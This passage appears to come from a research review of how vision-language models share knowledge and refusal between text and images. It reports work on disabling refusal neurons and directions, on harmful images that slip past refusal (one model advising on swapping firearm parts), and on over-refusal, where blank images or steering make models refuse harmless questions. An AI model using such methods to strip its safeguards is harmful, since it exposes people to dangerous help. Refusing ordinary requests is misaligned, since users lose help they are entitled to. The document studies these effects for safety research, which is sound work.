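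The same approach could test whether dangerous knowledge is shared between text and images. Researchers would find a direction using typed questions, erase it while the model processes a photograph, and ask a question that requires the knowledge. They would also need to check that the model can still name what the photograph shows and answer harmless questions about it. If the model still answered the dangerous question correctly, erasing the text direction would not be enough to protect against images, even if a probe had transferred well.

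## Which components a model uses to answer from an image and from text

A photograph and a word can produce similar internal states in a model even if the model doesn't use the similarity. To find out whether the model uses the same components to answer from both, researchers have to identify the set of components that produces each answer, which they call a circuit.

### How researchers find and check a circuit

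The components are mostly attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and feed-forward neurons, which transform the state at a single position. Researchers measure a component's importance with activation patching, which replaces an internal value with one from another input.

Suppose a model correctly answers "basketball" when asked which sport Dennis Rodman plays. Researchers ask it the same question about a tennis player and save the output of every component. They then repeat the question about Rodman, but replace one component's output with the one saved from the tennis question. If "basketball" no longer scores nearly as far above "tennis", that component matters for the task.

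Replacing a component's value during a run on unaltered input tests whether the component is necessary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the reverse test, in which researchers restore one component's correct value during a run on altered input to see whether it is sufficient. The result can depend on whether the substitute value is zero, an average or a value from another prompt.

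Patching every component separately would take too long in a model with billions of parameters. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, therefore used gradients to estimate the effect of all the replacements at once. They ranked the components by estimated effect, kept the top few percent, and checked whether this set could do the task while all other components received values from a different prompt. The check produces a score called faithfulness:

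faithfulness = (lead with only the circuit intact − lead with nothing intact) ÷ (lead in the full model − lead with nothing intact)

The lead is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. In an invented example, the lead is 6 in the full model, −4 with nothing intact and 4.5 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is (4.5 − (−4)) ÷ (6 − (−4)) = 0.85. For each task, Nikankin and colleagues used the smallest circuit they found with faithfulness above 0.8, so the circuits leave part of the model's behaviour unexplained.

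### Five tasks in text and in images

Researchers tested three open models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B, on five tasks they built to present comparable information as text or as an image. The models had to count objects in a list or a picture, solve a typed or drawn sum, give the colour of an object from its place in a row, recall a fact about a famous person or landmark, and say whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral. The circuit for a task, meaning the set of components the model uses to answer, contained on average 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images, partly because an image takes up more positions in the input.

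Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit into three parts, which process the data (the image or the text that replaces it), the question, and the final position, where the model produces its answer. To measure overlap, they divided the number of components the two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. They then adjusted the result so that 0% meant no more overlap than between random circuits of the same sizes, and 100% meant identical circuits.

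| Part of the prompt | Overlap between text and image circuits | Effect of exchanging the components |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | Little loss |
| Answer | 38% | Little loss |

The circuits for image and text overlapped by 18% on average. Some separation is unsurprising where the model processes the data, since image patches and words need different processing. The 12% overlap for the question is more surprising because its words are nearly the same in both versions. Even Gemma 3, whose language model Google trained on images from the start, had largely separate circuits.

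### Exchanging components between modalities

The last column of the table comes from a swapping test. For a typed question, for example, the researchers kept the text circuit's components for the data and the answer but used the image circuit's components for the question. They did the reverse for questions about images. As before, everything outside the mixed circuit received values from another prompt. The mixed circuits worked nearly as well as the originals when the swapped components handled the question or the answer, but swapping the data components worked no better than using random ones.

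Two components can have the same function without appearing in the same circuit. Suppose a model can count using either component A or component B, and both are active whether the objects are given in text or in an image. If A scores slightly higher on text and B slightly higher on images, a strict cut-off will put A in the text circuit and B in the image circuit. The circuits then have no overlap, even though the model could still count in both modalities if either component were removed.

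The results fit a shared store with separate routes better than a simple shared store or full separation, as long as the model also has several components that can do the same job. A simple shared store predicts high overlap once the model has read its input, and full separation predicts that every exchange will fail, but the results show neither. Redundant components could be a problem for unlearning, since disabling the ones in a text circuit might leave others that can still produce the answer.

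But the swapping test is weak evidence about where concepts are stored. If the components that handle "How many bananas are there?" for text also work for a picture, the model handles the counting question similarly in both modalities. It may still represent bananas differently in each, and most of the measured difference was in the components that process the data.

### How the unit and the threshold change the overlap

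The 18% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits for the same task would overlap within one modality. The comparison with random circuits corrects for size but does not measure that overlap.

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five text-only models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and the researchers varied only how common the words were. The circuits differed in structure between word frequencies, but also between repeated extractions at the same frequency. The connections specific to one frequency also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same methods did detect a difference in small networks trained to use two distinct rules, so they can identify separate mechanisms where these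 exist.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, kept the model and the task fixed and varied the researcher's choices, such as the scoring metric and the size threshold. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to work out which person in a sentence received something. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 yielded a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. In about 48% of the circuits, the computation was mainly in the early layers, and in 44% it was mainly in the late ones.

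By that standard, 18% between modalities isn't especially low, although Mahale counted connections and Nikankin and colleagues counted components. Mahale also found that the circuits were not functionally interchangeable, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite. Each study covers small text-only models and one or two tasks, so we can't tell from them what to expect in a VLM. The swapping test is more informative than the overlap figure because it measures what the components can do.

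A difference in circuit size also limits the overlap. If one circuit has 100 components and the other has 400, the overlap cannot exceed 25%, even when the larger contains all of the smaller. At the average sizes of 7% and 15%, the limit would be 47%. The adjustment for random overlap doesn't remove this limit. It is unclear how much the size difference lowered the figures for the question and the answer, since many of the extra image components probably belong to the image's own positions.

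Measuring a different unit can give a much higher overlap. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only model, on written maths problems with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams. Of the 6,312 neurons important in either model, 4,703 (74.5%) were important in both. They defined a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix, regardless of token position, and counted it as important only if removing it noticeably changed the model's output on every problem in the test set.

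That rule favours neurons the model needs for almost anything. Turning off the shared neurons reduced accuracy on a visual maths benchmark to zero in three VLMs, while turning off the same number of random neurons reduced it less. The shared neurons are therefore essential, but a model that could no longer write coherent text would also score zero. So the 74.5% does not rule out separate components for particular concepts.

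The results of patching also depend on how many positions researchers patch at once. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested models on pictures that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as an object's usual colour. Patching a single position, which locates fact retrieval well in text-only models, failed because the visual information was spread across many tokens. Patching every position changed 60% to 84% of the answers.

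### Image states come to resemble text states late

The data components differed most, so Nikankin and colleagues looked at the internal states at the data positions. For each image token, they found the most similar token in the matching text at the same layer, then averaged these similarities. The average rose gradually through the layers, in line with what Wu and colleagues had found for individual words. By the layers where it was high, much of the information had already moved from the image to later positions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) confirms this timing with patching. After the intermediate layers, replacing the states of image tokens no longer affected the answer, because the model was relying on the states of the words.

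If the image states become useful too late, supplying them earlier should help. Nikankin and colleagues ran each image through the model, saved the image states from a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. In Gemma 3, counting improved most when they moved states from around layer 36 to around layer 5. Across the tasks and models, this method raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text.

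The second run also gives the image more processing, which could explain the improvement by itself. As a control, the researchers did the same with text, whose states need no translation. The gains for text were smaller in about 79% of cases, so extra processing is probably not the whole explanation. Repeating the procedure on the same image usually lowered accuracy. The reported gain is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best. Still, the method raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test with ordinary photographs.

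*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) shows that some correspondence between words and pictures exists almost from the first layer, rather than only in late layers. Its method takes a word such as "Jupiter" and generates an image whose state at a chosen layer matches the word's. Even when the method targeted layer 1, the images looked like the intended concept. However, these images were built to match a word, so they don't show how closely an ordinary photograph would match it, and most of a photograph's state could still be specific to images.

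*A failure of Imagination* (2026) tested whether what models learn from images carries over to text, using a shape-counting task that is much easier with a picture than with a written description. Visual training had taught Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral to do well with the picture, but with the description they did about as badly as language models without that training. Qwen2.5-VL improved on the description only after extra training taught it to produce, from text, the internal states that the picture would have caused. At least for this skill, what a model learns from images doesn't automatically help it answer from text.

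### A visual space inside Gemma 3

Heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced circuits made of features in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They trained a transcoder for each layer of Gemma 3 4B. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few active features at a time (48 here), but it learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and manually grouped features with similar roles.

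Features that represented both how something looks and what it means appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. Most earlier features belonged to one modality, though some features for numbers seemed to combine both. The language model also still grouped things by how they look. A picture of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, and even some late features responded similarly to sea otters, seals and beavers, which look alike but belong to different families.

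Some of these features seem to carry knowledge. The sea otter picture activated one for the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. Pictures of planets activated features for rockets and space shuttles, though neither was in the pictures. Yang and colleagues interpret this as an association between visual features that doesn't depend on words. If they are right, unlearning with text may have trouble reaching some of a model's associations.

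One experiment tested whether visual features affect the answer by giving the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". Suppressing the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activating those for Earth changed the model's output to Earth. This shows that visual features control which planet the model names, but it doesn't show where the model stores facts about the planets.

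The study covers one small model and a few examples, and people decided what each feature meant. The interventions used a copy of the model in which transcoders replaced the feed-forward blocks, and transcoders only approximate those blocks. Lee and colleagues showed that autoencoders with many features can represent one concept as separate image and text features. Transcoders could do the same, so some of the separation before layer 20 could come from them rather than from the model.

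### Recalling facts

Factual recall, one of Nikankin and colleagues' five tasks, tests the knowledge most similar to what a developer might want to remove. The models had to identify the sport an athlete plays, the instrument a musician plays or the country a landmark is in. The researchers excluded images that revealed the answer, such as a basketball player holding a ball.

| Model | Accuracy from the name | Accuracy from the image | Gain from inserting late image states earlier | Share of the gap closed |
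|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 points | 6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 points | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 points | 13% |

The gains were far smaller than the 32% average, and in Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3 the control with text did better in more than half of the settings. This experiment therefore provides little support for the late-alignment explanation for facts. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may need more processing at the question to identify the person or place. The image circuits were four times as large as the text circuits in all three models (8% of components against 2% in Qwen2-VL, and 20% against 5% in the other two).

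The general pattern of overlap and swapping also held for facts, but the near-zero overlap at the data positions may matter more for facts than for the other tasks. In a typed factual question, the data is the name, and text-only models retrieve many facts in early feed-forward layers at the name's position. The part of the circuit that image and text share least may therefore include the part that looks up the fact.

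#### Earlier work on where models retrieve facts

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, were among the first to trace factual answers in VLMs. They gave LLaVA a photograph with a question such as "Which city is this building located in?", then replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal" so that the question no longer depended on the image. They then restored the internal values from the original question a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. Feed-forward layers 1 to 4 mattered most, compared with layers 4 to 7 in the text-only model LLaVA is built on. Image information reached these early layers mainly through about the last 36 of the 576 image tokens.

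Basu and colleagues could also correct LLaVA's mistakes by changing the weights of a single early layer. On about 450 questions it had answered wrongly, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and it was 0.76 when they reworded the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. But an edit can change an answer without altering the place where the model stored the original fact. Basu and colleagues tested the edits only on questions with images, so the results don't show whether a typed name would also produce the new answer.

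Their tracing method also leaves room for doubt. They altered the words and not the image, so restoring an early layer may partly have restored the original wording. Later experiments that altered the image gave a different result for LLaVA.

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* measured when the identity of a pictured subject reaches the rest of the model. For subjects that each model could name from a picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of factual questions correctly when given the name and 27.6% when given the image. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 47.6% and 43.3%. When asked for the spouse or parent of a pictured person, a model often gave that person's own name, as if it had completed only the first step of identifying them.

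The researchers asked LLaVA to name the subject of an image, then replaced its image states partway through the layers with those from an image of another subject. When they made the swap at layer 14 or earlier, the model always named the new subject, even when the original was a basketball player and the replacement was a company logo. It mostly named the original only when they made the swap at about layer 20 or later. This fits the proposal that the subject's identity arrives too late for the model to look up facts about it.

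One result doesn't fit that explanation. In two related models, the researchers compared subjects that the model could identify from very early image states with those that needed more processing. The gap between names and images was slightly larger for the first group (18.2 points against 15.4 in one model, and 18.3 against 17.0 in the other), though it should have been smaller if time were the only problem. The researchers suggest that the identity may be present early but not reach the question in time.

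#### When images use the same route as names

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found that training heavily affects how much accuracy a model loses when it answers from an image instead of a name. They tested 14 VLMs and counted only questions where the model had correctly identified the subject. Eleven were less accurate with the subject's image than their underlying language models were with its name. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19% from images, while the text-only model it was built from scored 30% from names. Gemma 3 12B scored 40% with either. Some of the LLaVA models' loss could come from visual training removing facts from the language model.

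They then altered the names or the images and measured which layers affected the answer. With names, all the language models used early layers at the name and middle to late layers at the final position. With images, the LLaVA models used only the middle to late layers at the final position, but Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both. This is the best evidence so far that some VLMs retrieve facts about pictured subjects in the same place as facts about named ones.

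Nikankin and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 12B and found almost no overlap between the components that process the image and those that process the text. Both results can be correct, because Venhoff and colleagues compared whole blocks within each layer, while Nikankin and colleagues compared individual heads and neurons. The model could process names and images in the same layers but with different neurons. Since unlearning changes weights, the finer comparison may matter more for whether unlearning transfers between text and images. Nikankin and colleagues did not exclude subjects that Gemma misidentified, so its lower accuracy on images may also come largely from failing to recognise people and places.

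Venhoff and colleagues also trained probes to identify pictured objects. The probes worked at every layer of Gemma 3 12B, but only from the middle to late layers of the LLaVA models. Their success in Gemma 3 12B's early layers needn't conflict with the late joint features in the smaller Gemma 3 4B, since a probe can identify an object from purely visual features.

To test whether the missing early step caused the LLaVA models' errors, the researchers took questions that the original language model got right and the VLM got wrong. They gave the language model the name and copied the outputs of its early feed-forward layers into the VLM. This corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions and 13% when they moved the VLM's own late image states to earlier layers. But the copied outputs may have contained the facts themselves,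 so the improvement doesn't prove that the VLM still had them.

Asking a model to describe the subject before answering avoids that problem, because the model has to use its own knowledge. This raised Pixtral-12B's accuracy on images from 36% to 48%, slightly above the 45% its language model reached with the same kind of prompt. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 28% to 37%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped by one percentage point. Unlearning with text might block answers that a model reaches by naming the subject first but not some that it gives directly from the image, so experiments on transfer should test both.

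## Whether refusal of harmful requests is shared between text and images

Refusal is easier to measure than dangerous knowledge, because researchers can count refusals without checking whether instructions for a weapon are correct. Experiments comparing dangerous text with dangerous images therefore often measure refusal, even though a model can refuse a request and still have the knowledge.

### What a model keeps when it refuses

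Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked three open text-only models questions that the models tended to refuse, such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They collected answers using prompts that get around refusal. Then they gave each model a harmless sentence saying only that a document described the country or occupation, and trained a probe to predict the collected answers from the model's internal states. For the largest model, the probe's predictions correlated with the answers at around 0.7 on most questions, and sometimes above 0.9. Probes trained on the models before refusal training often worked after it too, so the training seems to have left much of this information in place.

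The "information" here is the models' own estimates, which may be false. Some questions were about made-up names and had no correct answer. A probe could also predict a model's IQ estimates by detecting something related, such as a country's wealth. The experiment shows that associations can remain after refusal training, but it doesn't test knowledge of multi-step procedures.

Refusal may depend on a small part of a model's internal states. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced refusal to one direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* later reported several independent directions.

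Judging that a request is harmful is a separate step from refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal states of text-only models at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting added after the request. Harmful requests produced similar states at the end of the request whether or not the model refused them, but by the end of the prompt, the states grouped by whether the model refused.

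Zhao and colleagues then gave the models harmless requests and asked whether each could cause harm, allowing only the answers "Certainly" and "No". Pushing the internal state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing it along the refusal direction generally didn't. The second result is less convincing because a push towards refusal might itself produce the word "No". When a reader raised a similar point online, Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work by producing words of refusal and may not represent a decision to decline.

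They also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal, and that this signal varied more between kinds of danger than the refusal signal did. *HARC* describes a training method that links the two signals so that they are harder to separate. Text and images could therefore share only the facts about a dangerous subject, only the signal that a request is harmful, or only the mechanism for refusing.

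### Neurons that help cause refusal

The most detailed comparison of refusal in the two modalities is *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, in which Li, Zhang and colleagues studied ten open VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for individual neurons that help cause refusal, once using harmful typed requests and once using about 2,400 harmful images. Every image came with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity it showed. They counted a neuron only if it affected refusal significantly more than a set of control neurons did. Other neurons can take over when one stops working, so they repeated the search up to three times.

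They found 48 to 130 neurons per model for text, less than 0.01% of the total, and 0 to 9 for images, even though the image search covered an extra type of component. They then disabled each set and measured refusal on different prompts.

| Prompt | Average refusal rate before | Change with text neurons disabled | Change with image neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly harmful request | 92% | –43 points (from –8 to –87) | +1 point (from –1 to +6) |
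| Neutral request with a harmful image | 65% | –20 points (from 0 to –33) | +5 points (from –7 to +24) |

The averages in the last column cover the eight models with image neurons. Disabling these neurons had no consistent effect on refusal, and increased it in some models.

The 20-point drop suggests that the two modalities share part of the mechanism. Disabling the text neurons made refusals prompted by an image less common in nine of the ten models, which should not have happened if those neurons dealt only with harmful words. The tenth model, GLM-4.1V, had refused only 10% of the time before the neurons were disabled.

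The two starting rates differ, so proportions are more informative, as they are for the transfer ratio. On average, the models lost 47% of their refusals of directly harmful requests and 30% of their refusals prompted by images, a ratio of about 0.65. The models varied widely. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 85% of the first kind and 39% of the second, while Gemma 4 31B lost 27% and 30%. Qwen3.5-9B lost only 8% of its refusals of directly harmful requests but 35% of those prompted by images, so its "text neurons" mattered more for images than for explicit requests. Perhaps an explicit request is such a strong signal that the remaining neurons can still trigger a refusal.

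The text neurons might also affect only how a model words its refusals. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the drop in stock phrases such as "I cannot" with the drop in refusals as judged by another model. On one set of typed requests, the drop in judged refusals was 1.88 times the drop in stock phrases for GLM-4.1V, but only 0.09 times for Qwen3.5-9B, which mostly stopped using the phrases and declined in other ways. The table uses the judge's ratings, so wording alone doesn't explain its figures. But neurons that turn any decision to refuse into a reply would serve both modalities even if the model detected danger differently in each, just as the threshold in the foxglove network could block both typed and pictured answers.

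#### Why the image search found so little

The small number of image neurons is hard to interpret. Disabling them reduced refusal on other images from the same collection by a median of 17 points, but on new images the change was less than 4 points in seven of the eight models. The neurons therefore seem to respond to peculiarities of the collection, 83% of which came from one dataset.

The image search also missed neurons that matter. Disabling the text neurons reduced refusals of images, so a sensitive search should have found many of them, but this one found at most nine neurons of any kind in each model. Each text neuron may have too small an effect on images to pass the test alone, and the search could have missed other neurons for the same reason. The result is therefore better evidence that no small set of neurons controls refusal of images than that images have no refusal mechanism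 of their own. The clearest case is Gemma 4 31B, which refused more than 90% of the harmful images in the collection even though the search found no image neurons in it. The search found none in GLM-4.1V either, but that model refused only 5.7% of these images, so there was little to find.

### Five directions or fifty

Li and colleagues also claim that refusal of harmful text depends on about five directions and refusal of harmful images on at least 50. They found the directions that best separated harmful from harmless inputs, removed more and more of them from a model's internal states, and measured how far refusal fell. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they also report the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The table shows the change in refusal rate in percentage points.

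| Directions removed | Text, chosen directions | Text, random directions | Images, chosen directions | Images, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | –1 | –1 | –30 | –5 |
| 5 | –5 | –1 | –33 | –11 |
| 50 | –6 | –3 | –53 | –25 |
| 100 | –7 | –3 | –43 | –16 |

The effect on text levels off after five directions, but it never exceeds the effect of random directions by more than 5 points, in a model that refused about 91% of harmful typed requests in the main tests. Removing five directions left nearly all refusals in place, so the levelling off doesn't show that refusal depends on those five. The method may have found the wrong directions. Zhao and colleagues showed that the directions that separate harmful from harmless requests need not be the ones that cause refusal.

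Removing more directions lowers refusal on images further, but so does removing more random directions. After subtracting the random effect, removing one direction lowers refusal by 25 points, removing five by 22, and removing 50 by 28. A single direction therefore accounts for most of the effect beyond chance, which is nearly the opposite of the claim.

The other models also give little support to the claim that refusal relies on fewer directions for text than for images. In Qwen3-VL-32B, going from five directions to 50 increased the text effect from 3 points to 8 and the image effect from 13 to 22, so the text effect grew faster in proportion. In GLM-4.1V, five directions produced a drop of 48 points on text and 50 produced a drop of 52, which fits the claim about text well, but the model refused too few images for a comparison. The difference in the number of neurons is much better supported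 than the difference in the number of directions.

### Recognising danger without refusing

A model can recognize that a picture shows something dangerous and still not refuse. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept video. The models described basic features of harmful videos with 81% to 96% accuracy. When a harmful video came with a harmless-sounding question about the same subject, they refused 14% of the time and gave harmful answers 48% of the time. When the question was harmful, they refused 53% of the time. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless-sounding question moved the internal state less along the refusal direction than a harmful typed question did.

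Telling the models to summarise what the video showed and consider it before answering reduced harmful answers from 48% to 0.8%. The models evidently had enough information to refuse but normally didn't use it. However, this test included only harmful videos, so a model that refused everything would have done just as well. When the instruction also included a few worked examples, five of the six models refused more than 98% of the time.

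*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for images. In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed the danger and 53.3% when only the image did. The researchers read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures and judged that the model had ignored the dangerous part of the input in 37% of them and had responded to it without treating it as a risk in the other 63%. In one case, it correctly identified a firearm and then gave advice about swapping its parts.

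Models refuse more reliably when an image contains a harmful request in writing than when it shows a harmful picture. In Li and colleagues' tests, the ten models refused a neutral request with a harmful picture between 10% and 93% of the time, and an image of the written harmful request between 61% and 100% of the time. They seem to read the words and then treat them much like typed ones, which fits a shared refusal mechanism that pictures often fail to trigger.

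#### Images without any danger

A model can refuse a request that includes an image without detecting anything harmful in the image. Gemma 4 31B refused harmless questions 17.4% of the time when the picture was harmful and 19.2% when it was an ordinary photograph. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank image to harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as privacy and self-harm. Refusal rose by 23 to 51 percentage points in three of four commercial models, including from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. It barely changed in the fourth commercial model and in three open models. Experiments that compare refusal of text and images therefore need a blank image as a control.

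In older models, images had the opposite effect. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained probes on the internal states of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were about 90% accurate on text. When they replaced a description in the text with the image itself, accuracy fell to about 60%, and the probes classed about 70% of the harmful requests as safe. Probes trained on the image version reached only about 65%, so the images had made information about harm much harder to read, rather than only shifting how it was represented.

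### Using refusal directions from text on images

If images and text share a refusal signal, a direction calculated from text alone should also distinguish harmful images from harmless ones. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested such a direction as a way to strengthen refusal. To calculate it, they took a model's average internal state on harmful typed requests that it refused and subtracted the average on harmless ones that it answered. Then they asked vision-language models to describe images, and amplified the part of the internal state that lay along this direction.

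At most layers, this made the models refuse harmful images more often than harmless ones. But it also caused many unnecessary refusals, because images of every kind produced states that pointed towards refusal. At one layer, Gemma 3 4B refused 96.4% of harmless images.

Suppose a harmful photograph scores 5 along the refusal direction, while a harmless one and an image of random colours each score 4. By these scores, both photographs seem to warrant refusal. If we subtract the 4 that any image would produce, the harmful photograph scores 1 and the harmless one scores 0. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this common part from randomly coloured images and subtracted it, then pushed a state towards refusal only if its corrected score was above zero. They needed no harmful images to set this up.

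| Model | Harmless images refused, before and after | Harmful images refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% |

When the same rule was used to push Qwen3-VL towards refusal, it refused 78.5% of harmful images and 2.2% of harmless ones, so the states produced by harmful images must already have pointed further in the direction found from text. This difference is good evidence of a shared signal, though one too weak in most cases to cause refusal without the push. The refusals alone would be weaker evidence, because a VLM writes its answers to text and to images with the same output layers, so a push towards refusal should work on both. The direction also increased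 refusal of harmful videos paired with harmless-sounding questions, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5.

Some models need the correction. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of harmless images and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%. Even with it, InternVL3.5 refused about 10% of harmless images, up from 0.5% previously. Qwen3.5 rarely refused harmless images, but its accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The other four models kept their scores. All of these refusal rates come from matching stock phrases, and the image test only asked for descriptions, so they don't show how well the method would block dangerous instructions.

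Xiao, Cui and colleagues found the same trade-off with directions that contrast harmful text with dangerous image requests that the model had failed to refuse. Adding these directions made the model more likely to refuse dangerous images, but it generally made the model more likely to refuse harmless ones too. Directions from layers just before those most closely tied to refusal were more selective. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that text-based methods can fail when only the image shows whether to refuse, because images contribute so little to the decision. Its method adds a training term that teaches the model how its internal state should change in response to the image alone.

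### Why refusal cannot show where knowledge is stored

Li and colleagues' experiment also shows that a model can lose most of its refusals and keep its general knowledge. Disabling 48 neurons in Qwen3-VL-2B reduced its refusal of directly harmful requests from 93% to 6%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 50.8% before and 51.1% after. In all seven models tested this way, the score changed by no more than 0.3 points. MMLU doesn't test whether a model knows how to make a weapon, but these results give no sign that the neurons store facts.

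The researchers measured whether a model refused, not whether its answers were correct. A model that doesn't know how to make a weapon can still refuse to explain it, because it only has to recognise what the request is about. It can also give a confident but wrong answer to a dangerous request, which a judge might count as harmful. So neither a refusal nor a harmful-sounding answer reliably shows what the model knows.

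Refusal results don't show whether a model stores dangerous facts once or separately for each modality. One VLM might store the facts about a poison twice, once for words and once for pictures, but refuse both kinds of question with a single mechanism. Disabling that mechanism would make it answer both, as if it had a single store. Another VLM might store the facts once but have separate refusal mechanisms for typed and pictured requests. Disabling only the mechanism for typed requests would make it answer typed questions while still refusing pictured ones, as if it had two stores. Experiments that use text to make a model unlearn harmful answers, and then count its harmful answers to images, are ambiguous for the same reason. To find out how the facts are stored, researchers have to change what a model knows through one modality and check whether its answers are still correct in the other.

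## Teaching and unlearning facts in one modality and testing in the other

To test what a model still knows after unlearning, researchers need questions with short answers that they can mark right or wrong. Most have therefore used facts about invented or famous people, such as names and birthplaces, although these are much simpler than a dangerous procedure.

### Teaching a model new names

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people, each with a name and a distinctive appearance. They used an image generator to make photographs of each person and a language model to write descriptions. They then trained Gemma 3 4B to name each person from either the descriptions or the photographs, and tested it with a new description and a new photograph of each person.

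After training on descriptions, the model named everyone from a new description but only about 35% of them from a photograph. After training on photographs, it named everyone from a new photograph and 62% to 68% of them from a description. Guessing would give 1%, so the names carried over in both directions, but better from pictures to words. The descriptions covered people's appearance, so the model had to recognise someone in both modalities. The experiment therefore tests recognition more than knowledge of facts linked to a typed name.

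Several changes helped the model learn without helping it transfer what it learned to the other modality. When the model trained on a single photograph of each person, accuracy began to fall after 25 passes through the data because the model was memorising that photograph. Using a new photograph or description in each pass fixed this, but for a given accuracy in the training modality, accuracy in the other modality was about the same as before. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 learned more names than the 4-billion version, but a similar share carried over. Telling the model to recall what it had learned from the other kind of input made no real difference.

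Names carried over better in both directions when Wen and colleagues added captioned photographs of similar invented people to the training data. Captioned photographs of ordinary scenes didn't help. If this holds for other subjects, a model that has seen many captioned pictures of laboratory equipment may share more of its knowledge about that equipment between text and images than one that has only read about it.

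#### From a picture to a name to a fact

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model can use a picture to recall a fact it has seen only with a written name. They trained one model to name people from descriptions and another to name them from photographs. They also taught both models each person's favourite number, using only the name. Both models gave the right number for 99% of the names. They then asked the models for the number without giving the name.

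| Model learned names from | Correct number from a description | Correct number from a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11% | 5% |
| Photographs | 27% | 65% |

The 65% is good evidence that a model can use an image to retrieve a fact stored with a name, as the hypothesis of a shared store with separate routes predicts. But the model trained on descriptions could name everyone from a description and recall nearly all the numbers, yet it combined the two only 11% of the time. So a model can have both links and still fail to connect them. Removing a fact stored with a name should affect answers about pictures only to the extent that the model reaches them through the name.

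#### Other evidence on teaching

Training on text sometimes transfers better than training on images. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of everyday cultural knowledge, training on text questions consistently improved answers to image questions. Training on image questions improved text answers less, with gains of 8.6% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and only 1.2% to 3.8% for three other models. Unlike Gemma 3, which could not have known the invented names, these models may already have known many of the answers. If so, the training partly taught them how to use what they knew.

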